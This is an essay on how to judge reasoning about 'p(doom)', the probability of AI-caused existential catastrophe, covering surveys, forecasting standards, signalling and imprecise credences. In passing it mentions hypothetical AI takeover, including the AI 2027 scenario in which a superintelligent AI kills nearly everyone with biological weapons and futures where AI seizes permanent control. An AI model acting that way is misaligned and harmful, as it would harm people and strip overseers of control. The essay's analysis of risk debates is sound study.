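# Fair standards for judging how people reason about AI risk

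## What p(doom) is and the standards used to judge it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential risk this broadly, but note that people who quote a p(doom) typically mean extinction within the twenty-first century. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that other speakers also count the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A p(doom) figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the speaker names the event and the deadline.

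For years, p(doom) circulated mostly among AI researchers and people who study long-term risks. It reached a much wider audience in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. The columnist Tim Harford (2026) wrote in *The problem with P(doom)* that the term was "suddenly mainstream". As the term spread, so did accusations of irrationality, which people make against each other for giving a high figure, giving a low one, or refusing to discuss the matter. Calling someone irrational assumes some standard of good reasoning, but accusers seldom say which standard they are using.

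### How far the estimates differ

Individual estimates of p(doom) cover almost the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust and any estimate a wild guess. Scribner, who collected these figures, also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who gave 10% to 20% and called it a gut feeling.

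Surveys at least fix the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert, the one in the middle when all the answers stand in order, gave these probabilities:

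| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A person's overall probability depends on how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress must follow one of these two paths. Someone who accepts both figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 10% chance arrives at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. Someone who accepts the same figures but gives rapid progress a 90% chance arrives at 9.2%. The second total is more than three times the first, even though the two people disagree only about how fast AI will progress.

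In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how probable human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine answers of 70% or above accounted for much of the gap between the mean and the median.

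This 25% and LEAP's 10% answer different questions, so they don't show that the summit's leaders think AI is two and a half times as dangerous as LEAP's experts do. LEAP asked about deaths that AI directly causes, while the summit question named no cause, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. The thresholds also differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which threaten around a tenth of the world's people but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which allow no recovery. Only LEAP's question covers a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild, while only the summit's covers a future in which AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone. One summit respondent put extinction itself below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The same person could therefore consistently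 answer 2% to LEAP and 25% at the summit.

The respondents differ too. Many of those at the summit presumably entered the field because they already thought the risks were serious, so they are a poor sample of informed opinion in general. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of a broader group, 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Its wording was close to the summit's but named AI as the cause. Over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed widely after months of trying to persuade each other.

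### An accusation from each side

Alexander is also one of the two parties to the best-known dispute of autumn 2026 over who is reasoning badly. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) says in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

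Pinker has doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and denied ever having called Alexander paranoid. He stood by the claim that most of the "doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material, but added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. A sharper remark comes second-hand from Hollis Robbins's *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a mock verdict in Rand's voice, in which Pinker answers Alexander's estimate with the phrase "moods with decimal points".

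In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) makes the countercharge that Pinker has been wrong about AI progress so many times that he is "just being stubborn". Alexander lists occasions, starting in 2019, when Pinker doubted that AI systems would get much better. In 2022 the two men disagreed over whether larger language models would still fail at problems such as adding one trophy to two trophies on a table. Pinker guessed that they would, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the systems of the time could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

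### Credence and the four standards

A credence is the strength of a person's belief in something, expressed as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who states a p(doom) is, at face value, reporting a credence. People who call a credence irrational may have any of four standards in mind.

A person's credences are coherent if together they obey the laws of probability. One of those laws is that two things cannot be more likely together than either is alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Someone who gives a 30% chance to rain on Saturday, and a 40% chance to rain on Saturday that spoils his barbecue, has broken this law, and we can see the mistake without waiting for Saturday. Coherence is a weak test because it concerns only how the numbers fit together. Yampolskiy's 99.99% for doom is coherent as long as he gives 0.01% to its absence, and a person who swapped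 the two figures would be just as coherent.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on about a fifth of the days for which a weather forecaster announced a 20% chance of rain, she is well calibrated at that level, and rain on any one of those days is no evidence against her. Judging calibration therefore requires a record of many forecasts, which is a problem for p(doom). The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock taught the field to tie each prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, but Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Forecasts of smaller harms partly avoid this problem. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and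 the general public 35%. People will be able to check those forecasts, but it is a separate question how much accuracy on them would indicate about accuracy on extinction.

Ecological rationality is the standard of judging a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where a person uses it. For example, a traveller in a strange town might pick the fuller of two restaurants. This rule takes no effort and works well if most of the diners are locals who have tried both, but it works badly next to a coach station, where a restaurant may be full only because a coach has just arrived. "Trust the specialists" and "ignore anyone who predicts the end of the world" are also rules of thumb. To call someone irrational for following one, a critic needs evidence about the setting, such as how often specialists have been right about comparable questions.

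A procedural standard judges how a person formed and revised a belief, whether or not the belief turned out true. A juror who makes up her mind before hearing the defence has reasoned badly even if the defendant is guilty. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes falling short of this standard. He divides the debate into layers: the arguments that first come to mind, the common replies to them, and the replies to those replies. Until recently, he admits, his own case against extinction risk came from the first layer. In January 2025 his main argument was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He had also avoided reading about the subject, partly for fear of the moral responsibilities he might then have to face. He admits only to faults of procedure. He remains too uncertain to recommend any particular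 view of the risk, and his earlier lack of alarm could still prove correct.

### When falling short deserves blame

No one fully meets these standards. For example, arithmetic alone proves that 1,000,003 is a prime number, so on the strictest account of coherence a perfect reasoner gives that statement a credence of 1. Someone who puts the chance at one in five falls short of that ideal but has done nothing wrong. The standards are similarly demanding for uncertain matters of fact. A complete set of credences about twenty yes-or-no questions assigns a probability to each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers.

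An ideal of this kind describes perfect reasoning and can show people what would count as an improvement. But it is fair to blame someone only if they could have done better with the time, information and abilities they had. This condition does not excuse someone who learns that two of their published figures contradict each other and keeps repeating both. It also allows us to expect more of some people than of others. A researcher who advises governments on AI risk has had reason and opportunity to check the figures, while a member of the public who picks a number for a pollster may have had ten seconds to think.

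### Questions to put to any charge

Four questions help to sort a fair charge of irrationality from an unfair one.

1. What standard does the accuser invoke? "Your numbers contradict each other" and "you ignored the replies" are different complaints and call for different evidence.
2. Does that standard apply to this person and this question? Nobody can have a calibration record on human extinction, and a passer-by does not owe the same diligence as a professional.
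3. What would show a breach? An accuser who cannot describe the evidence that would clear the accused has not made a testable charge.
4. Would the same test convict the other side? A critic who lists the biases that might push estimates up, and never looks for those that might push them down, has applied the test to one party only. So has one who infers from "nobody knows the probability" that the probability must be low.

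Alexander's complaint about stubbornness holds up fairly well. It is procedural, and it concerns Pinker, a public intellectual who has written about AI for years. To support it, Alexander must show that Pinker made a prediction definite enough to fail, that it failed, and that Pinker did not revise his view afterwards. The trophy sum is a clear failure, but the doubt about "exponential" improvement is much less definite. Pinker can dispute the claim that he failed to revise, because a better model does not refute his stated view that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others. Even if the complaint were proven, it would concern the pace of AI progress, which is only one part of a p(doom). The same test applies to people who are worried about AI. When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors regarded 2027 as the most likely year, with median dates somewhat later.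 If 2027 passes uneventfully, they too will have something to revise, but not much, because even the most likely single year can be improbable.

"Preposterous" is harder to assess because it invokes no standard. If Pinker means only that the scenarios are very improbable, he is disagreeing with Alexander about the world, not criticizing anyone's rationality. "Moods with decimal points" is a criticism of procedure, that the number came from no method. Alexander could answer it by showing which considerations produced his estimate and what evidence would change it. But a critic who makes this charge has to apply it to low estimates as well as high ones. LeCun's ranking of doom as less likely than nuclear holocaust needs a method as much as Alexander's one in five does, even though LeCun gives no number.

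## Whether a stated p(doom) is a belief, a guess or a show of allegiance

The phrase "moods with decimal points" suggests that some p(doom) figures do not express beliefs. Coherence and calibration are standards for credences, so they apply to a stated figure only if the speaker has a matching credence. A football supporter who tells a pollster that his team is 100% certain to win may know that it could lose, and it would be silly to accuse him of poor calibration. People who answer questions about AI and extinction may also be showing support for a side. Others may never have considered the matter and pick a number because someone asked for one. On paper, these answers look like those of people who have thought about it for years.

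### What the number refers to

Isaac King, who wants AI risk taken seriously, has urged like-minded people to stop talking about p(doom), partly because speakers use it for different events. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone, however far in the future. Many others mean the next ten years, and some include nuclear war and climate change. Someone who thinks today's language models are a dead end but expects a later kind of AI to be very hard to control can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. People also differ on what counts as doom. Some expect AI to kill almost everyone but keep a few thousand humans alive to study, and they report a p(doom) near zero because they count only extinction.

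Speakers also leave out the conditions their estimates depend on. Suppose Anna thinks an unrestrained race between AI companies would carry a 60% risk of doom, but gives such a race only a 10% chance because she expects governments to step in. If she puts the risk at 2% when they do, her p(doom) is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%. Ben is certain the race will happen and thinks it carries a risk of 8%. They report almost the same number, yet Anna believes government action greatly reduces the risk, and Ben may see little need for it.

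It can also be unclear whose judgement a figure reflects. A researcher whose own analysis points to 90% may report 40% after allowing for the many informed people who disagree. The researcher could honestly report either figure, but if ten researchers each move their figures towards the others' before reporting them, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

People can sincerely state a p(doom) without specifying which event they mean, and they can usually clear up the ambiguity in a sentence. They are at fault if they refuse to clarify, or if they quote a figure for the loss of human control as though it were a figure for extinction.

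Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, dislikes p(doom) estimates. In 2008 he advised against using "non-numerical procedures to create what appear to be numerical probabilities", and he has warned that forcing intuitions into this form may "do violence to your own mind". He prefers to ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction, because the answer shows how they think the danger works. But this question doesn't specify who would adopt the policy or how far it must reduce the risk to count as preventing extinction. One policy might cut the risk to 1% and another only to 40%.

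Yudkowsky clearly has a firm belief but thinks a number expresses it badly. A sceptic who dislikes giving numbers may be in the same position. Even numbers that express beliefs badly can be informative when they are far enough apart. In a debate on AI policy, the physicist Max Tegmark put p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put it below 0.1%. The host thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about what to do. Listeners might have learned nothing if the two had said 20% and 30%.

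### Answers that depend on the question

The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Believing in Shmeliefs* (2024) that most people who answer survey questions about political claims or conspiracies have no earlier opinion to report. To get to the next question, they choose whatever seems to fit their other opinions at that moment, so many survey answers are neither settled beliefs nor pretences.

An experiment connected with the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran, shows how far such answers can move. The organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, asking for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample ten events with their odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked the participants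 to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The medians were as follows:

| Extinction by 2100 | Asked as a percentage | Asked as odds, with examples | The first answer is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment's figure of 1 in 30 million is for extinction caused by AI, though some accounts give it as the figure for extinction from any cause.

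The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The examples of rare events may have lowered the answers. The percentage format may have raised them, because everyday percentages, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election, mostly lie between 5 and 95. Someone who vaguely thinks "possible, but very unlikely" could write 1% on one form and one in a million on the other. It would be a mistake to treat either column as what the public really believes, whether the person quoting it is a worried campaigner citing the 2% or a sceptic citing the 1 in 30 million, because both answers depend partly on how the question was asked.

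The experiment did not include superforecasters or specialists. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among them, since specialists mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to moving between percentages and odds. But a smaller effect could still be large. The XPT's AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. If the change of method divided their figure by a factor a thousand times smaller than the public's, that factor would still be 600, and their estimate would fall to 1 in 20,000.

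Surveys that all use percentages can also give very different impressions. In earlier work described in Rethink Priorities (2024), the research organisation asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, and a journalist could truthfully report either number. The median is also far above the XPT graduates' 2%, although the two surveys asked different groups of people.

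Specialists can also have trouble with survey questions. In 2025 the first LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard noticed a problem with the figure, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal identified the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The survey question was what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, but the report presented this forecast of the panel's votes as the probability of rapid progress itself.

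An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The average share she expects is therefore 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. That is her best answer if the organisers grade forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does. If they graded by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Neither answer matches her credence of 23%. Mistaking the 36% for her credence can also distort estimates of catastrophe. Someone who accepted the later LEAP medians for 2100, 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow, would estimate the risk at 3.8% if they gave rapid progress a 23% chance and 4.9% if they gave it 36%.

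The institute corrected the report. Its researcher Ezra Karger defended asking how the panel would vote in 2030, because the organisers can check that forecast even if people still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. He also said the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point. But one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can now say what the 23% measures, even if every respondent answered in good faith.

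### How a belief can work as a signal

The charge of allegiance draws on work in philosophy and psychology. Funkhouser (2020), in *A tribal mind*, notes that people are biased towards beliefs that their group welcomes. He argues that some of these beliefs, such as climate change denial, work as signals that lead other people to treat the believer better. In *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), a post for a Cardiff University blog, he compares them to a peacock's tail, which gets in the way but attracts mates. Accurate beliefs, he says, help people get what they want from the world, while popular ones help them make friends, find jobs and show loyalty. He thinks that people are usually unaware of the social motive.

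In *Signalling, commitment, and strategic absurdities*, Daniel Williams explores the hypothesis that groups embrace beliefs that outsiders find absurd as a way to show commitment. Unlike a belief that everyone shares, an absurd one can distinguish a loyal member from a stranger, because a person with no attachment to the group would have little reason to put up with the ridicule it invites elsewhere.

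Philosophers disagree about whether these states are beliefs at all. In his notes on *The Signaling Mind*, a book in progress, Funkhouser calls them "genuine beliefs and literal signals". Neil Van Leeuwen argues that many religious and ideological "beliefs" are a different attitude, partly because they guide behaviour inconsistently. In one study, Christians were more likely to bid in charity auctions on Sundays than on other days. Levy replies that a genuine belief can have inconsistent effects when its content is vague or its consequences are hard to work out. For example, many people who accept the theory of evolution would not notice when a claim about viruses conflicts with it.

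This disagreement affects which standards apply to p(doom). If Funkhouser's account fits a person who says "30%", that person has a credence, and a critic can ask whether it is coherent and well calibrated. If the person is only cheering for a side, the critic can object to the cheering but has no credence to assess.

Researchers have tried to measure cheering in surveys, which they call expressive responding. They usually offer some partisans money for correct answers and compare them with partisans who are offered none. The paid group gives more accurate answers, which suggests that some of the unpaid group knew better than they said. Levy considers this evidence equivocal, since people who want the money may report what they think the experimenter believes. He finds an experiment by Schaffner and Luks much stronger. They showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations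 of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was plainly smaller, so the 15% of his voters who chose it almost certainly didn't believe their answer.

Neither method is easy to apply to p(doom). A researcher cannot pay people for accuracy about extinction in 2100, and no answer is as plainly wrong as choosing the emptier photograph. The studies show that some people misreport their beliefs to support a side, but they don't estimate how many do so about AI.

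Some survey respondents answer as a joke. Alexander once joked about a "lizardman constant", the roughly 4% of people who will tell a pollster that lizardmen rule the world. Levy doubts that the share is constant and thinks it can be much higher. Even 4% can distort an average. If 96 people give AI extinction a 2% chance and four say 100% as a joke, the mean rises to almost 6% while the median stays at 2%.

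### High figures, zeros and refusals

People have suspected ulterior motives behind p(doom) figures for about as long as the term has existed. In one of its earliest recorded uses, in 2010, Tim Tyler warned against consulting a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted donations to save the world. King complains that many people now use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the community worried about existential risk. He recalls a joke on Twitter that anyone whose figure was too low could be turned away from the community's "cuddle pile". The joke is thin evidence, and King labels his essay speculation.

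In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates, but not for near ones. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. This pattern could come from people expressing allegiance when no result would soon prove them wrong, or from people who sincerely think that dangerous AI is decades away.

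A p(doom) of 0% can also be a show of allegiance. Among people who use "doomer" as an insult, giving a very low number is an easy way to look level-headed. But some people answer zero for other reasons. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, most of the answers of exactly zero came from superforecasters. They made up about half of the participants and had no obvious reason to take a side. Some may have thought extinction impossible, and others may have rounded down a tiny number. A tiny number is not a sign of bad faith either. When the philosopher David Thorstad had to give a probability in 2021 for doom from AI by 2070, he said 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Readers on the forum LessWrong were incredulous, but at least a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave lower figures for extinction from AI.

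Refusing to give a p(doom) can also show allegiance. People who doubt the danger seem less willing to give a figure than people who fear it, so someone who calls the number meaningless may mainly be telling an audience which side they are on. But Yudkowsky, who fears the danger, also objects to the number, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued at length that nobody has good enough evidence to produce one. Before calling a refusal tribal, a critic should check whether the person also refuses when the number would help their own side.

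### Tests for a real credence

Asking people whether they believe their stated p(doom) reveals little. Levy describes how someone can hold an exciting claim alongside a duller one that is easier to defend, and check only the duller one when challenged. A man who puts doom at 95% might ask himself whether he believes it, recall that AI could be dangerous, and feel reassured without examining his number. A man who says 0% might do the same after recalling that nobody has proved the danger.

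It is better to ask for the number in several ways. An interviewer could ask for a percentage one month and for odds the next, without reminding the person of the earlier answer. If 5% becomes one in a million, the person had no definite credence, or at least none that a single figure could capture. Consistent answers don't prove that the number is a belief, because someone who has repeated "99%" on stage for years as a slogan will give it in any format. A credence should also respond to evidence, so the interviewer needs to ask what would raise or lower it.

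The interviewer can also vary the event and the date. A person who gives the same figure for extinction by 2030, extinction by 2100 and the collapse of civilisation is probably expressing general alarm or calm. But someone who expects the first superintelligent AI to seize control within days and kill everyone soon afterwards has good reason to give nearly the same figure for takeover and extinction. A person can also memorise a precise definition without having thought about how likely the event is.

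Bets are a popular test of sincerity because they make insincerity cost money. An ordinary bet on extinction fails because nobody who wins by predicting doom can collect. One attempted fix is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried friend $100 in 2026, and she agrees to pay back $250 in 2050 if humanity is still there. If safe savings earn 3% a year, $100 grows to $203 by then. If she gives doom a 20% chance, she expects to repay only four times out of five, so any repayment below $203 ÷ 0.8 = $254 is a good deal for her. But a friend who gives doom no chance at all would also accept these terms if her bank charged 4% interest, because she would owe the bank $256 on the same loan. Over 24 years, a difference of one percentage point in interest has about the same effect as a 20% p(doom). The sceptic also has to trust the friend to pay. Bets on smaller disasters avoid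 these problems, but they only reveal how likely people think those disasters are.

The remaining test is whether people live as though they believed their figures. Critics sometimes cite worried people who still pay into a pension, but this is weak evidence of disbelief. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is roughly 1% a year, which lowers the value of saving for next year about as much as losing one percentage point of interest, and few people would stop saving for that. Career choices are also hard to interpret. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% and works at Anthropic, which builds the technology. A critic may infer that he does not believe his number, but he may believe it and think that safety research inside the company lowers the risk. For most people, changing jobs would barely affect the risk, so a nurse who gives doom a 20% chance can reasonably go on nursing.

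Giving up money or friends for a cause looks like better evidence that a person means what they say, but if Williams is right, such sacrifices also make a signal of commitment convincing. They therefore show that the person cares about something, which could be the danger or the group. Incentives also run in both directions, since some people earn their living by studying the risk and others by selling products whose buyers would prefer not to hear about it.

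A stated p(doom) can be both a sincere belief and a show of allegiance. Imagine a researcher who reads the arguments, arrives at 30%, and takes a job among colleagues who respect her for it. She believes her figure, but if new evidence points to 10%, she may be slow to accept it because a lower number would disappoint her friends. An engineer whose colleagues laugh at "doomers" may be just as slow to give up his 0%. Both hold real beliefs, and the fair criticism of either concerns how they form and revise them. A critic would have to show, for example, that the person's figure changes with the audience while the evidence stays the same, or that the person checks unwelcome arguments much more harshly than welcome ones. Showing that the person's friends approve of the number is not enough, because friends approve of true beliefs too.

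## Whether a reasonable person must give a single number

A sincere belief may be too vague to express as a number, and people who agree about the evidence on AI can still disagree about whether to give one. Critics of p(doom) call it false precision, a charge Wright (2026) makes in the title *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. According to Harford, even Hinton, who recently called 10% "not unreasonable", added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. People who do give figures object that someone who refuses can hint that the risk is tiny or enormous without having to defend a claim.

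The term "false precision" doesn't literally fit many of these figures. Hubinger's "above 10%" is only a lower limit, and Amodei's 10% to 25% is a range. The more serious complaint, expressed in the phrase "moods with decimal points", is that the numbers come from no method.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory or judgement, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

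Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though people disagree about which comparison to use.

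Astronomers can use theory to estimate how often a huge asteroid should hit Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency varies with size. No comparable equations describe technological progress or the behaviour of governments. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not settle whether people could control such an AI.

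The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because nobody can tell from it who overestimates very rare events. They add that nobody would believe a skilled election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens were about to land. Forecasting has improved since they wrote. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance declines on less traditional ones.

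Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that nobody can derive a p(doom) that a sceptic would have to accept. That doesn't make every figure as good as any other, and they don't write as if it did. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts the limit for optimists near 0.015%. The remark is an aside about the word "techno-optimist", but it makes sense only if rough figures are informative.

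### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, which should not rely on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans developers from releasing AI models openly, for example, it must be able to explain why they should bear a real burden to prevent a speculative harm.

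Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, who must justify their probabilities and answer the suspicion that the figures are inflated. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but treat these as outside their subject because nobody is using low estimates to justify restricting anyone.

A burden of proof governs what people do while a question remains open, not what they believe, so a juror can vote to acquit and still think the defendant is probably guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and one reader of the essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. People can sometimes know whether a measure raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with seat belts and road deaths. But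 whoever makes such a claim has the burden of arguing for it.

Which side should bear the initial burden of proof is also debatable. Restrictions impose costs on developers, but if the danger is real, unrestricted development imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. A company that wants to store explosives next to a school has to show that the plan is safe. Whether advanced AI is more like the explosives or an ordinary new product depends partly on how dangerous it is, so the two sides cannot settle who must prove what without addressing their disagreement about the danger.

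In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out the views behind a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and want to measure how far AI can automate AI research so that society gets early warning. They favour a broad portfolio of defences centred on society's resilience. None of their four starting theses relies on a p(doom), which fits the 2024 advice to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Their work is also a counterexample to the idea that people who distrust p(doom) estimates are avoiding the subject of AI risk.

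### What a rough number is good for

Responding to the 2024 essay, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Numbers also make changes of opinion easier to track. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. But these forecasters had news to react to and an answer within months, so their success is little evidence of how well people can forecast extinction.

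Another of Hickman's examples is a better argument for numbers, though perhaps an unintended one. She imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of doom at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which the sceptic thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk means the probability of doom is at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. If the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and "I'd be more worried", nobody could have found the mistake.

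Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them with new evidence, add that choices imply rough probabilities. Suppose a town can spend £1 million on a barrier that would certainly prevent £20 million of flood damage. If money is all that matters, the barrier is worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 5%. A council that turns it down acts as though the chance is lower, even if it insists that nobody can forecast floods. Small changes in the probability of extinction matter a great deal. Gowers points out that lowering it by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average.

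Still, the council's decision shows only that it treats the chance as below 5%, which could mean 4% or 0.001%. If some councillors doubt that the barrier would work, the decision shows even less. The Bayesian argument therefore counts against people who claim to have no view while choosing as though they had one, but it doesn't show that they need an exact figure.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* proposes another approach, based on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, prefer cheap measures that they can reverse, and decide in advance which observable harms would justify doing more. This is sensible advice, but someone still has to set a budget, which implies rough limits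 on the probability, just as the council's decision did. The essay also assumes that Bayesian credences must be precise, a requirement many theorists have dropped.

### Ranges instead of points

An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The usual formal version is a credal set, which *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means the set includes its boundary. For a single event, such as doom by 2100, the set gives an interval of probabilities, for example from 1% to 20%. Someone who thinks 1% and 20% are equally good estimates and averages them has a precise credence of 10.5%. Someone with an imprecise credence declines to average them, because the evidence doesn't determine how much weight each estimate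 deserves.

The main objection to wide ranges is that people who hold them learn slowly and often cannot choose. If a person puts the probability of doom between 0.1% and 50%, the odds run from 1 to 999 up to 1 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor, which is how much more probable the evidence is if doom is coming than if it is not. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 is strong, yet it widens this range to between about 1% and about 91%. Raising the whole range to at least 90% takes a Bayes factor of 8,991, whereas a person who started at 50% needs only 9. If the range includes every probability between 0 and 1, no amount of such evidence will narrow it.

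Choosing is difficult when the range includes the point at which the decision would change. Suppose a safeguard costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 5%. For someone whose range is 1% to 20%, the expected loss without the safeguard is between 1 and 20, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy it. One remedy is to compare options only by their worst expected outcomes, a method that *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies to machine learning. This favours the safeguard, since a certain loss of 5 is better than an expected loss of 20. But the person now acts like someone with a credence of 20%, and the low end of the range has no effect. The rule doesn't always favour caution about AI either. If the safeguard might backfire and bring the worst expected loss to 30, the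 rule favours going without it.

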